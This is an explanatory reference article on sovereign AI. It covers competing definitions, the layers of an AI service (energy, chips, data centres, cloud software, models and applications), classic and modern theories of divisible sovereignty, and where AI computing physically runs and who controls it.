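# Sovereign AI: what states can control when chips, clouds and models cross borders

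## What is sovereign AI, and what does an AI service depend on?

Sovereign AI is a state's ability to develop, run and govern the artificial intelligence it relies on without another state's permission. Governments use the term for quite different efforts. Chile and Taiwan fund their own open-source models for cultural autonomy, France and Brazil are building up the institutions that oversee AI, and the United Kingdom has committed £500 million to a Sovereign AI Unit meant to support growth and national security. These examples come from *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026), a commentary by researchers at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The commentary traces the demand for sovereign AI to a fear of relying too heavily on a few suppliers, such as OpenAI, DeepSeek and Nvidia, and on their home countries, chiefly the United States and China.

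People often confuse sovereign AI with three older terms. As *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) uses them, data sovereignty is about whose law governs the data of citizens and the state, cloud sovereignty is about where a service is hosted and who can get into it, and digital sovereignty is the broadest term, for a nation's control over its information systems as a whole. Sovereign AI overlaps with all three and also covers chips and models. For example, a country can store all its patient records domestically, under its own privacy law, and still have no control over the model that processes them.

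### Owning, controlling or choosing

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the design of AI chips, defines sovereign AI by ownership. *What Is Sovereign AI?*, a post by Lee on the company's blog, describes it as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own "infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". Lee counts infrastructure as a nation's own even when its chips come from abroad. One of the post's examples is the French cloud company Scaleway, which owns a supercomputer containing 1,016 Nvidia processors. The definition leaves out where Scaleway would get more processors and who could refuse to sell them, an omission that suits Nvidia's interests as a seller.

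Other writers put control first. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to "understand, develop, and regulate" AI systems, and so to keep control over them. This requires expertise as well as legal powers, since a ministry may have the right to regulate a model but no staff who understand what it does. On this view, a country that buys its chips abroad can still have a fair degree of sovereignty if its engineers and regulators understand the systems and can change them. IBM's definition, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes in a survey of the field, is also about control but covers organisations as well as nations. A bank that runs AI on its own servers therefore counts as sovereign, whether or not its country does.

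The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation that advises governments, defines sovereignty more loosely. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) describe it as "agency and choice". By their definition, a state is sovereign if it can decide deliberately how to use AI, has real options among suppliers, and has a fallback if access from abroad fails. They argue that a state wants control, access to the best systems, and consistency across its own policies, but cannot maximise all three. A government that insists on owning everything may end up with worse AI than its neighbours, which they also count as a loss of sovereignty.

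The main argument against the ownership view is mostly about cost. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, conclude that almost no country could build the whole supply chain at home, because minerals, chips, networks and models each have bottlenecks in different places. That conclusion suits Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC, which all fund Brookings, one of the two think tanks behind the work. But it is hard to dispute, and the Stanford researchers and Song and colleagues also reach it. The Stanford researchers warn that the choice view, for its part, can give a government a false sense of security, because the vendors keep their leverage.

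These readings differ widely in practice. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) contrasts the European Union, where a proposed law would restrict foreign cloud companies' access to sensitive work, with Malaysia, which hosts data centres of both Amazon and China's Alibaba so that it can always switch between them. This gives Malaysia a choice of supplier but exposes infrastructure on its territory to American and Chinese law. That may be a sensible trade-off by the Blair Institute's standard, but it looks like a step backwards if sovereignty is measured by control.

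The question of whose permission a state needs applies to all of these positions. Owning a machine gives a state little long-term control if replacing it requires a foreign licence, and three competing suppliers protect the state less than they seem to if all three answer to the same government.

### From internet sovereignty to a sales pitch

In June 2010 a Chinese government white paper rejected the view of early enthusiasts that the internet lay beyond the reach of states. The official English text, in China Daily's *White paper on the Internet in China* (2010), says that "within Chinese territory the Internet is under the jurisdiction of Chinese sovereignty". According to China Media Project's *Internet sovereignty* (2015), the white paper formally brought the term "internet sovereignty" into Chinese politics. Europe worried more about privacy and reliance on American cloud companies,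 which led to rules on personal data. Around 2018 the concern spread from data to AI. *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race* (Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) dates the appetite for self-sufficiency in AI to that year's trade war between the United States and China. In June 2018 the British technology investor Ian Hogarth published *AI Nationalism*, an essay predicting a new kind of geopolitics in which governments would protect national champions, block foreign takeovers and perhaps eventually nationalise AI companies. He feared that countries without such companies would slide into a dependence close to "a new kind of colonialism". Nvidia built a business on these concerns. According to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris audience in November 2023 that "every region and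 every country needs to build their sovereign AI". Nvidia published its definition of sovereign AI in a blog post on 28 February 2024, and by that May it was describing sovereign AI to investors as a "multibillion dollar" line of business, according to DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* (2024). Meinhardt and colleagues put that business at roughly $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue.

### The layers of an AI service

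Whichever definition a state uses, it has to apply it to an AI service made up of several layers, each of which needs the one below. Engineers call these layers a "stack", and writers divide it differently. *Sovereign AI* (2025) has four pillars: data, compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs models), models and norms. CSET cites a "five-layer cake", and Belli counts eight layers, including education and cybersecurity. Six layers are enough to follow a working service from the bottom layer up.

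The bottom layer of an AI service is energy and a site. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), a survey by an engineer at the network-equipment maker Ciena, reports that a single AI data centre draws tens to hundreds of megawatts. The machines also produce more heat than older buildings can remove. Above roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, a level now common, air cooling alone is not enough and operators turn to liquid cooling. Some sites then run into limits on water. Substations and permits take longer to obtain than computers, so a country with money and chips may still have nowhere to run them. This layer is also the most territorial, because the land, the grid connection and the water permit all fall under the local government.

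An AI service also depends on accelerators, chips built for the calculations that AI requires, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). One company designs the chip, usually in the United States, and another manufactures it. Song and colleagues note that Taiwan makes nearly all of the advanced ones.

Accelerators sit in a data centre. The operator is the company that keeps the machines working or sells services from them, and it doesn't have to own the building. A local telecoms firm may own the building while a foreign cloud company operates the machines, or the other way round. The operator usually matters more than the owner for questions of control, because its staff can access the machines.

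Cloud software runs on top of the hardware. Meinhardt and colleagues describe it as a virtual layer of computing, storage and networking. It lets many customers share the same machines without seeing one another. The software checks who is making a request, finds a free machine, logs the use and bills the customer. Much of the world's supply comes from the hyperscalers, a few very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They write the software centrally and can update it remotely, so the people who control a data centre's software may work on another continent.

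A model is a file of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Anyone with the file can run the model if they have suitable software and chips. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the weights private and sell only the model's answers.

The last layer is the application that people see, with its screens and instructions, and the data it feeds to the model. A government department can build this layer itself or pay a local firm to do it, and the data is often the government's own.

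### Training a model and running it

Training a model and running it both use these layers. Training produces the weights. The developer has the model predict each next piece of an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights slightly whenever a prediction is off. Running the model, which engineers call inference, leaves the weights unchanged. The chips use them to compute an answer to each request.

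Training and running a model therefore have different physical requirements. Cruzes describes training as thousands of accelerators working in step, with very heavy demands on power, cooling and the network between the chips. A delay in one part holds up the rest, so a training job is hard to move or split across distant sites. Running a model is a steadier workload, and an operator can put copies of the weights in many places, preferably near users, who notice slow replies. For these reasons, Cruzes rates the portability of training as low and that of running as medium, though these qualitative ratings depend on the size of the system and the generation of hardware.

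So a country far too small to train a leading model may well be able to run one. Training and running also create different kinds of dependence. Training happens before the service opens, generally in another country, and nobody can undo it once the weights exist. Running the model, by contrast, has to work for every request. The dependence on training returns gradually, as the model ages and users start asking for the new version. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on, say, local medical language, falls between the two. It takes far less compute than training from scratch, but it starts from weights that somebody else has made.

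### One request to a health ministry's assistant

In a hypothetical mid-sized country without a chip industry, the health ministry offers clinics an AI assistant that answers questions and summarises patient records. An American developer owns the model and does not publish its weights. The model runs in a data centre inside the country that an American cloud company operates. This example uses health care because Song and colleagues name it, along with national security, as an area where a state needs some computing capacity at home in case access from abroad breaks down.

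A nurse in a district clinic asks for a summary of a patient's history before an appointment. The application fetches the record from the ministry's database, adds the ministry's instructions and sends everything as one block of text. Every part of the service so far is domestic, since a local contractor wrote the application and the ministry holds the data under national law.

The text then reaches the cloud software, which recognises the ministry's account, records the request and assigns it to a machine. The cloud company owns this software, and the engineers who maintain it answer to managers in the United States. The machine is in a building inside the country, a few dozen kilometres from the clinic, and runs on electricity from the national grid. The technicians there are probably citizens, but they work for the American company's local subsidiary.

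The machine's accelerators, which are American-designed and made in Taiwan, hold the model's weights in memory. The developer trained the model in the United States, and the ministry can query it but cannot take a copy. The chips generate the summary, and the cloud software returns it to the nurse within a few seconds, without the patient's record leaving the country.

The Stanford researchers point out that "compute sovereignty" may refer to the territory where a data centre stands, the nationality of the firm that owns it, or the nationality of the chip supplier. The ministry's arrangement meets the territorial standard, so an official could truthfully call the service local. It fails the chip standard, and it also fails the ownership standard if the cloud company owns the building as well as running it. To keep working, the assistant also needs software updates, replacement chips and new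 versions of the model from abroad, and two American companies must remain willing to serve the ministry. That decision may not be entirely theirs, since both companies have to obey the American government.

Sovereignty in its classic sense is supreme authority within a territory, and the Atlantic Council starts from this meaning in defining sovereign AI. The country in the example has that authority over much of its assistant. Its parliament can set rules for the use of patient data, its inspectors can enter the data centre, and its courts can fine the cloud company's subsidiary. In an emergency it could seize the building and everything in it. But its authority ends at its border, so it cannot order engineers in the United States to keep the software running, compel the developer to hand over a new model, or direct a factory in Taiwan to send more chips. The ministry shares practical control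 of the assistant with a cloud company, a model developer, a chip designer and a chip manufacturer, all of which answer to other governments.

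## Can sovereignty be divided or shared?

The health ministry in the example has authority over its assistant but only partial control of it. Political theorists have argued since the sixteenth century about whether a state in that position is still sovereign. Some hold that sovereignty is all or nothing, because somebody has to decide when authorities disagree. Others treat it as a set of powers that different bodies can hold, and can point to many historical examples of such division.

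### The case for a single last word

Jean Bodin, a French jurist, published his theory of sovereignty in 1576, during a civil war between France's Catholics and Protestants. According to *On the Indivisibility of Sovereignty* (Bartelson, 2011), Bodin saw the chief mark of a sovereign as the ability to make law for everyone without anyone else's consent. The powers to tax, coin money and declare war followed from it. Bodin preferred kings, but he allowed that a minority or the whole people could be sovereign instead. He thought sharing sovereignty between a prince, the nobles and the people was "impossible and contradictory", because they would fight until one of them won. He blamed the weakness of Denmark and Sweden on kings and nobles who had never settled which of them was supreme.

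Thomas Hobbes reached a similar view in *Leviathan* (1651), after England's own civil war. In his theory, people form a state by authorising one person or assembly to act for all of them, and they become a single state only because they share a single representative. "Powers divided mutually destroy each other," he wrote. He argued this partly because powers that look separate depend on one another. A ruler who commands the army but cannot raise taxes cannot pay the soldiers, so whoever controls the money also has some control over the army. The parts of an AI service depend on one another in the same way, so a state that controls the building and the electricity but not the software may have little control over the service.

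This position still has defenders. The political scientist Alan James, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* entry, argues that sovereignty is either wholly present or wholly absent.

### The case for separate powers

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, in the chapter *The Division of War Into Public and Private* of *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), called a power sovereign if no other human will could annul its acts. He agreed with Bodin that every government needs a final authority. But he accepted, in a passage that Bartelson quotes, that several people may hold supreme power jointly or each hold a different part of it. To find out who holds which part, a lawyer should look at the intention of whoever conferred the power. Grotius wanted a king and people who divide power to fix the limits in advance, by place, person or circumstance. He rejected the idea that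 the people should obey only while the king governs well, because they would never agree on what governing well means.

Historians disagree about how far this takes Grotius from Bodin. Bartelson thinks Grotius still assumes that a single supreme authority exists in principle, even where nobody can say exactly where it lies. Blom and Somos (2020), by contrast, stress that divided sovereignty is important to Grotius's view of global order.

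Whether an authority is supreme is a separate question from how many matters it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry keeps James's point that sovereign authority must be supreme, but allows it to extend to some matters and not others. Many EU countries, for example, have the final say over their defence but not over their trade policy. On this view, each subject has a final authority, but different bodies can hold it for different subjects. Bartelson goes further and argues that the idea of indivisible sovereignty made division possible in practice, because it gave people an idea of what there was to divide.

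Hobbes could still reply that somebody must decide which subject a dispute belongs to. The sale of an AI chip to a foreign hospital could be a matter of trade, health or national security. If three bodies each have the last word on one of those subjects, somebody must still interpret the boundaries between them to decide which body rules on the sale.

British India is a good test of this. Under British rule, some 600 princely states covered about two-fifths of South Asia and held a third of its people, according to *Jousting Over Jurisdiction* (Saksena, 2020). Indian princes governed these states, while the British ran their defence and foreign affairs and posted officers to their courts as advisers. In 1879 the colonial government began to require a licence to capture wild elephants, and a year later it extended the rule to an area that included the state of Keonjhar. Keonjhar's maharaja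 protested that he had an absolute right to the elephants in his territory, and that the extension broke British treaties with his predecessors.

British officials answered claims like his with a theory of divisible sovereignty. Its best-known advocate, the jurist and colonial official Henry Maine, treated sovereignty as a bundle of powers that a prince and the British could divide between them. The princes' side took a view closer to Bodin's, that sovereignty was absolute within a territory, and each side had picked the theory that suited it. The British also declared themselves the "paramount power" and claimed that this gave them a right to interfere inside the states to keep the peace.

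Keene (1998), in *The colonising ethic and modern international society*, finds divided powers well beyond India, tracing Grotius's idea of divided sovereignty through Dutch colonial administration in Indonesia and the westward expansion of the United States. Keene argues against the usual picture of world politics as a society of separate sovereign states, and thinks this picture rests partly on reading Grotius as a believer in absolute sovereignty.

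So powers over one territory can be divided for long periods. But the colonial cases support Hobbes on one point, because no neutral body could rule on the limits of a prince's powers, and the stronger party claimed the right to decide. A government that accepts a split of powers over its AI has reason to ask who will interpret the terms.

### Krasner's four meanings

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "sovereignty" to mean several things. The American political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished four of these meanings in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999) and showed that states often have one kind of sovereignty while lacking another. The definitions here follow Yew, Creasey and colleagues' *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), and most of the historical cases come from Krasner's *The Hole in the Whole* (2004).

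*International legal sovereignty* is recognition by other states, which brings the right to sign treaties. The People's Republic of China governed its territory effectively from the 1950s, but many states refused to recognise it until the 1970s. Ukraine and Byelorussia had recognition abroad from 1945, but Moscow ruled them.

*Westphalian sovereignty* means that outsiders have no part in a state's internal authority. The name refers to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, although Krasner notes that the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel first spelled out the principle a century later. Communist Poland lacked Westphalian sovereignty, since Soviet officers ran eight of the twenty sections in its Ministry of Internal Security.

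*Domestic sovereignty* concerns how a state organises its authority and whether that authority works. In the late 1990s Sierra Leone had a flag and diplomats, but its government took in less than a tenth as much revenue as Palo Alto, a Californian city of 59,000 people.

*Interdependence sovereignty* is a state's ability to regulate the goods, people, money and information that cross its border. The United States had little such control over alcohol between 1920 and 1933, when smugglers brought it in despite an import ban.

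Prohibition is also a case of authority without control. Authority is a recognised right to make the rules, and nobody doubted that the American government had it. Control is the practical ability to make something happen or stop it. Krasner's international legal and Westphalian meanings are about authority, interdependence sovereignty is about control, and domestic sovereignty involves both. Control can also exist without authority. For example, a cloud engineer may be able to open a patient's record even though the contract and the law forbid it.

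### Pooling, delegating and sharing

Krasner's scheme explains how a state can give up powers and remain a state. The state uses its international legal sovereignty, the right to sign treaties, to give up some of its Westphalian sovereignty. EU members have done this on a large scale. In 1991, the international relations scholars Robert Keohane and Stanley Hoffmann described the result as "pooled" sovereignty.

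States pool sovereignty when they make joint decisions in which any of them can be outvoted, as EU members do on trade. They delegate it when they hand decisions to a separate body, such as the European Court of Justice, whose rulings override national law. Andrew Moravcsik, in *The Choice for Europe* (1998), explains both largely as ways of making promises credible. A government that could veto every later decision, or ignore the court, could back out of a bargain when it became inconvenient. Its partners would know this and offer less.

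Pooling differs from ordinary dependence because each member has a say in the common decision. The health ministry has not pooled control over the assistant with the cloud company or the American government, because it has no say in the company's decisions about its software or in American decisions about who may buy chips.

In 2004 Krasner proposed another arrangement, "shared sovereignty", for states too weak or badly run to govern well alone. A recognised government would sign an agreement letting outsiders run part of its internal administration jointly with its own officials for an indefinite period. His companion article, *Sharing Sovereignty* (2004), lists the possible partners as international or regional organisations and, in some cases, stronger and better-governed states. The weaker state would give up some Westphalian sovereignty to gain domestic sovereignty.

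States have shared sovereign powers with outsiders before. After the Ottoman Empire defaulted on its foreign loans in 1875, it agreed to let its foreign creditors choose the members of a Council of the Public Debt. From 1881 the council controlled several of the empire's revenues, including those from the salt and tobacco monopolies. More recently, Sierra Leone's government and the United Nations set up the Special Court for Sierra Leone by treaty to try war crimes. The UN Secretary-General appointed three of its five appeal judges and two of the three judges in each trial chamber, and the court took priority over national courts.

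Krasner worked out one new use in detail, for oil and other natural resources. All the money from a project would go into a trust account abroad. The host government would appoint half of the trust's directors and the World Bank the other half, and a majority of directors would have to approve every payment. The directors would answer to the courts of the rich country where the trust was based, so a corrupt government at home could not simply overrule them. To persuade rulers to sign, importing countries could refuse oil from projects without such a trust.

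That last step is troubling, because a ruler who can sell oil only on these terms has consented in just a weak sense. Krasner concedes that an agreement looks less legitimate the more unequal the bargaining was. The practical results were also modest, and governments are reluctant to give up these powers even when they need the money. For an oil pipeline through Chad and Cameroon, the World Bank secured an international advisory group with no power beyond giving advice, after some members of the bank's board objected to stronger versions.

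### What a right to leave is worth

Pooled sovereignty may look like just a revocable loan. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union allows any member to withdraw, and the others cannot veto it. If a state can take its powers back, it seems to have kept the last word all along. The United Kingdom's departure is strong evidence for this view. Its voters chose to leave in 2016, and it left in January 2020.

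Grotius had already seen why it matters whether a transfer of power can be revoked. He tells how the soldiers who had chosen Valentinian as Roman emperor then made a demand he disliked. Valentinian answered that electing him had been their choice, but granting requests was now his. Grotius concludes that those who set up a power keep control over it only if its continued existence depends on their will. By that test, EU members have kept control over the power they set up, unlike Valentinian's soldiers.

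But a right gives its holder little control if using it would do too much harm. Krasner argues that, with no final authority above states, any lasting arrangement between them must be a "self-enforcing equilibrium", in which everyone able to upset it believes they would be worse off if they did. EU governments have often disliked particular decisions but stayed because leaving looked worse. The Ottoman government could have thrown out the debt council, but foreign lenders would then have stopped lending. In each case the right to end the arrangement existed but did not decide what happened from day to day. Britain did leave the EU, but leaving took more than three and a half years from the referendum, and the country then applied most EU rules for the rest of 2020 with no vote on them.

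The objection is therefore right about authority and the reply about control. A member state has the final say over whether it stays in the EU, but it can still be outvoted on trade policy. What a state stands to lose by leaving can also change. Communist governments in central Europe looked secure while the Soviet army backed them, and they fell when it no longer did.

A cloud company can usually end a contract just as its customer can, and losing one health ministry may reduce its revenue very little. The European debate mostly lacks this complication of commercial dependence, because EU members have no power to expel one another.

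### Applying the theory to AI

Huynh applies three of Krasner's meanings of sovereignty, "roughly", to AI policy. Westphalian sovereignty becomes independence from outsiders in a country's AI use, infrastructure and policy. Domestic sovereignty becomes a country's capacity to carry out its own AI laws. Interdependence sovereignty covers what crosses the border, which now includes data, computing capacity and capital. A measure that strengthens one kind can weaken another, and Huynh wants governments to say which kind they are pursuing.

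Huynh uses India as an example of a state with more authority than control. In February 2026 its government issued rules that require labels on AI-generated media and oblige large platforms to use automated tools to catch unlawful material. In July the BBC reported that Instagram had allegedly run paid advertisements in India directing users to child sexual abuse material, which suggests that the ads had passed the automated review. The government ordered Instagram's owner, Meta, to disable the content within a day of the report. It had the authority to issue that order, but it could not run the review itself because the system belonged to Meta.

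The other meanings are harder to apply. Huynh says the EU's proposed cloud law would strengthen Westphalian sovereignty by shielding sensitive work from foreign legal demands, but that Europe's interdependence sovereignty stays weak while it relies on American hyperscalers. Yew and colleagues classify European "sovereign cloud" projects under interdependence sovereignty because they keep data inside the EU. Both readings are defensible. Huynh also counts Malaysia's choice between American and Chinese clouds as a gain in interdependence sovereignty, which seems a stretch. Having two suppliers improves Malaysia's bargaining position, but it doesn't let Malaysia regulate what either country sends or withholds.

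International legal sovereignty, which Huynh leaves out, fits AI least well. Yew and colleagues connect it to alliances through which states gain standing in AI. Their main example is a guide for small states that Singapore and Rwanda presented at the United Nations in September 2024 on behalf of a forum of 108 countries. Such a coalition may help its members bargain, but no country's legal recognition depends on its AI.

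Another problem is that Krasner's scheme is mainly about states, while companies hold much of the control over an AI service. *Digital Disintegration*, an essay in *International Organization* (Weymouth 2025), argues that governments are reacting to the power of private AI firms as well as to each other. Weymouth calls this power "infrastructural" because firms decide who gets access to AI by controlling its technical foundations. Nvidia supplies 92% of the graphics processors in data centres, and TSMC makes 65% of the world's contract-manufactured chips. Nvidia also owns CUDA, the programming interface that most AI developers use, so its technical choices act as rules for people who never voted on them. OpenAI similarly sets rules through the terms of use for its models.

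International trade law offers little help, on this account, because it was designed to restrain states. Governments have therefore turned to their own measures, such as export controls and bans on foreign platforms, and to what Weymouth calls "techno-blocs", alliances that include companies as well as states. The United Arab Emirates, for example, agreed to adopt American security standards and offered finance and cheap energy in return for access to the best chips from Nvidia, a private company.

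Weymouth calls the leading firms "digital warlords", which overstates their independence. The essay describes American controls, in place since October 2022, that restrict Nvidia's sales to China, and a company that needs an export licence is still subject to a state. Those controls were a move against a rival state. Another of Weymouth's examples, the taxes that several governments have put on digital services, does target companies. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that governments fear both companies and foreign states and often cannot separate the two, since a foreign state may exert power over them through a company.

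### The four powers

A checklist for AI therefore has to name companies as well as states and distinguish rights from practical abilities. The checklist used from here on was devised for this reference, not taken from Krasner or anyone else, though each of its questions draws on the older dispute. Its questions cover four powers over any layer of an AI service.

- **Who sets the rules?** This is authority, and law-making was Bodin's chief mark of a sovereign. More than one state may claim it over the same machine.
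- **Who can read the data?** This is a matter of control, and includes people who have the technical means but no right to look.
- **Who can stop the service?** Grotius called a power sovereign if nobody else could annul its acts. Here the test is whether someone else can switch off what a government has switched on.
- **Who can replace the supplier?** This is the right to leave, and the answer has to include what leaving costs and how long it takes.

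The cloud software under the health ministry's assistant is a good test of whether sovereignty can be divided or shared, because none of it is visible from the clinic. The ministry's own government and the US government both set rules for this software, and they may give the cloud company conflicting orders.

The ministry can read the records, and the cloud company's engineers may be able to as well, since they maintain the system that handles every request and the model ordinarily needs readable text to summarise it. A contract can forbid the engineers to look, and technical safeguards can make it much harder. How far the ministry can rely on those safeguards depends partly on whether its own staff can check them.

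The ministry or a national court can turn the assistant off. The cloud company can also suspend the ministry's account from abroad, and the American government may be able to order it to. The assistant therefore keeps running only while all of them allow it. Control over whether the assistant runs is the ministry's weakest power, and the location of the data centre does almost nothing to change that.

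The ministry can end its contract, much as an EU member can leave under Article 50. To replace the service, it would then need another cloud with enough suitable chips, the model developer's agreement to run the model there, and a contractor to rebuild the connections to the patient database. If the service were suspended in an afternoon and replacing it took a year, the clinics would have to read the files themselves until the replacement was ready. The ministry could shorten the gap by keeping a second provider ready and regularly testing the assistant on it, but it would have to pay for this every year, even if the service were never cut off.

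## Where does AI computing take place, and who runs the data centres?

The health ministry's contract in the earlier example names a data centre inside the country, so the ministry knows where its assistant runs, but many customers of AI services don't know where theirs run. A cloud company can send two requests from the same office to different countries, and a customer can rent chips on another continent. A country's share of the world's AI computing therefore depends on whether one counts the machines within its borders, the machines its companies run, or the machines its people use.

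### How a request reaches a machine

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions. As Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins explain in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), a region is a cluster of connected data centres in one area, usually named after a nearby city, and a developer who rents machines has to choose which region to use.

A customer who buys a model's answers rather than the use of a machine often doesn't choose where the model runs. The customer's application sends each request to a single web address. The cloud company's software looks up which regions have a copy of the model and free accelerators, rules out any that the contract excludes, and forwards the request to one of the remaining regions. If the nearest region is busy, the request goes further away. The answer comes back along the same route, and nothing on the user's screen shows where the model ran.

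A distant data centre adds little delay. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a data centre 6,000 kilometres away adds at least 60 milliseconds to the round trip. That may matter in a spoken conversation, but it is small compared with the several seconds a model can take to write a long answer. Spare capacity and regulation are stricter limits on where the work can run. Cruzes (2026), in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, draws on earlier research into moving cloud work between regions and names both as constraints alongside response time.

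The contract determines where the provider may process a customer's requests. Microsoft, for example, has sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud on three kinds of terms. Under regional terms, the model runs in the region that the customer picks. Under "data zone" terms, Microsoft may use any of its regions within a larger area such as the European Union, and under global terms it may use any region in the world that has the model. Even under global terms, the data that Azure stores for a customer stays in the customer's chosen area. A ministry on global terms could therefore truthfully say that it stores patient records at home, even when a data centre abroad processes them. The wider terms are usually cheaper or offer more capacity.

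Companies can offer this choice because models are easy to copy. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer that in about two minutes. The copies are identical, so the answer doesn't depend on which one handles the request.

The copies affect who has control. A government that seizes the machines on its territory gets one copy at most, and the service continues everywhere else. The company can remove the copy from one country and still serve customers there from a neighbouring one, unless the law or a contract prevents it.

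A single request is still normally processed in one building, because the chips working on an answer exchange data for every fragment of text they produce and so are usually placed close together. An auditor with access to the cloud company's logs could therefore find out where a given patient's record was sent. Without the logs, the ministry has to rely on what the company tells it.

### Renting chips in another country

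Some customers rent the machines directly to train or adapt their own models. Suppose a university team in Kenya needs a machine with eight accelerators for a week. The team opens an account with an American cloud company and requests a machine in the company's Frankfurt region, and the cloud software reserves one. The team logs in, uploads its text, trains the model and downloads the weights. When the team releases the machine, the company can then rent it to another customer, such as a German carmaker.

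If a user in Kenya rents chips in a German data centre run by a US company, no chip crosses a border. The computing is counted in Germany by territory, in the United States by operator, and in Kenya by user. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compare countries by the location of their machines, but warn that location does not settle who uses them, since customers can reach many of these systems remotely. Renting is common even among the biggest users. Most developers of frontier models, the most advanced of their time, do not own the chips they use, according to estimates in *AI Chip Owners* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

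Once the Kenyan team has the weights at home, it no longer depends on Frankfurt, but it still needs a machine to run the model on. Renting computing power abroad also weakens any policy that relies on keeping chips out of a country. For this reason, the United States began requiring licences in November 2026 for advanced chips abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

Although customers can easily use distant machines, the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* gives three reasons a government might want some at home: faster responses, local jobs and investment, and the power to enforce rules on the machines. The last is the most relevant to sovereignty, because a government's inspectors have no right to enter a building in another country.

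### Training one model at several sites

Training is harder to split across distant sites than running a model because the chips must keep exchanging results. Groups of chips train copies of the model at the same time, each on a different batch of text. Each group calculates how its batch would change the model's weights, and the groups then average these changes so that the copies stay identical. They repeat this exchange at every step, and a training run may have hundreds of thousands of steps.

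To train a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, every site must send 20 gigabytes per exchange. Inside one building, special cables carry that in a fraction of a second. Over an internet connection of one gigabit per second, it takes 160 seconds, and the chips are idle for most of that time. Over 100,000 steps, each site would spend about 185 days sending two million gigabytes.

A different method cuts the number of exchanges. Researchers at Google DeepMind published a well-known version, DiLoCo, in 2023. Each site starts with the same weights and takes many steps alone, on its own share of the text. The sites then average the changes in their weights and start again from the result. If they do this every 500 steps, a run of 100,000 steps needs 200 exchanges. Each exchange is as large as before, so the traffic falls by a factor of 500. Each site sends 4,000 gigabytes in total,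 which takes about nine hours on the same connection.

However, this method can produce a worse model than training in one place, because the sites' copies of the model diverge before they are averaged. The problem generally grows with the number of sites and the time they train separately. Each site also has to be large enough to train a full copy of the model, so the method lets several medium-sized data centres work together but doesn't help a country that has only a few chips.

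The largest public run of this kind by early 2026 was probably the one that produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Templar, a project on the Bittensor cryptocurrency network, trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text) with participants who joined over ordinary internet connections. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this run took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations. Meta reported about 80 times as many, 3.8 × 10²⁵, for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024. Other developers have since used more computation than Meta did for that model.

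That gap exists partly because volunteers have fewer chips than Meta. A group of governments with a large data centre each could do much better with the same method, but nobody has shown that it works at the scale of the leading models. The large companies instead connect their own sites with very fast private lines. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several of its data centres in 2023 and still combined the results at every step. With this approach, a single company controls all of the training, even when it is spread across several sites.

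If partners trained a model across sites in different countries, the basic version of the method would give every site a complete copy of the weights, so no partner could keep the finished model from the others. Any partner could also leave during the run with whatever the group had trained so far.

### Counting by territory, provider and chip

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, an Oxford study by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), uses the same three standards for "compute sovereignty" as the Stanford researchers: where the data centres are, who owns them and who supplies their chips. It applies these standards to nine cloud providers that together have about 70% of the world market. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three are Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three are European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud).

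Cloud companies have to tell customers what they can order, so the researchers used the providers' public websites and ordering pages to list every region and record which accelerators it offered. They found 225 regions. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries offered accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, a news report on the study. In 24 of those countries, at least some of the chips were suitable for training, while the other nine had only chips suited to running models. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa the only African one.

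The EU has 27 cloud regions with accelerators, compared with 26 in the United States and 22 in China. But only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have such regions run by a domestic provider. Even fewer countries qualify if the chips must also be domestic, since most of the accelerators come from Nvidia, a US company.

The researchers caution that the second result covers only nine large providers, and that smaller local clouds may supply a good deal of the computing in their home markets. A country with a capable domestic provider outside the nine would look more dependent in this study than it is.

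The study builds on *Compute North vs. Compute South*, for which the same three researchers did a similar count across six providers in October 2023. They sorted countries by the best chip on offer. "Compute North" countries had chips suited to training, "Compute South" countries had older ones more useful for running models, and "Compute Desert" countries had no public cloud accelerators. In the study's country table, 17 economies belonged to the North (counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China) and 13 to the South, which left all others in the Desert.

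China had 27 regions with Nvidia accelerators at the time, and the United States had 22. But the Chinese regions mostly offered the V100, a chip from 2017, while eight American regions already had the H100, from 2023. The only other region with the H100 was in the Netherlands. American export controls explain the lack of new chips in China, but not why most other countries had old chips too. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that new chips may reach American data centres first, or that early demand in the United States attracted more investment there.

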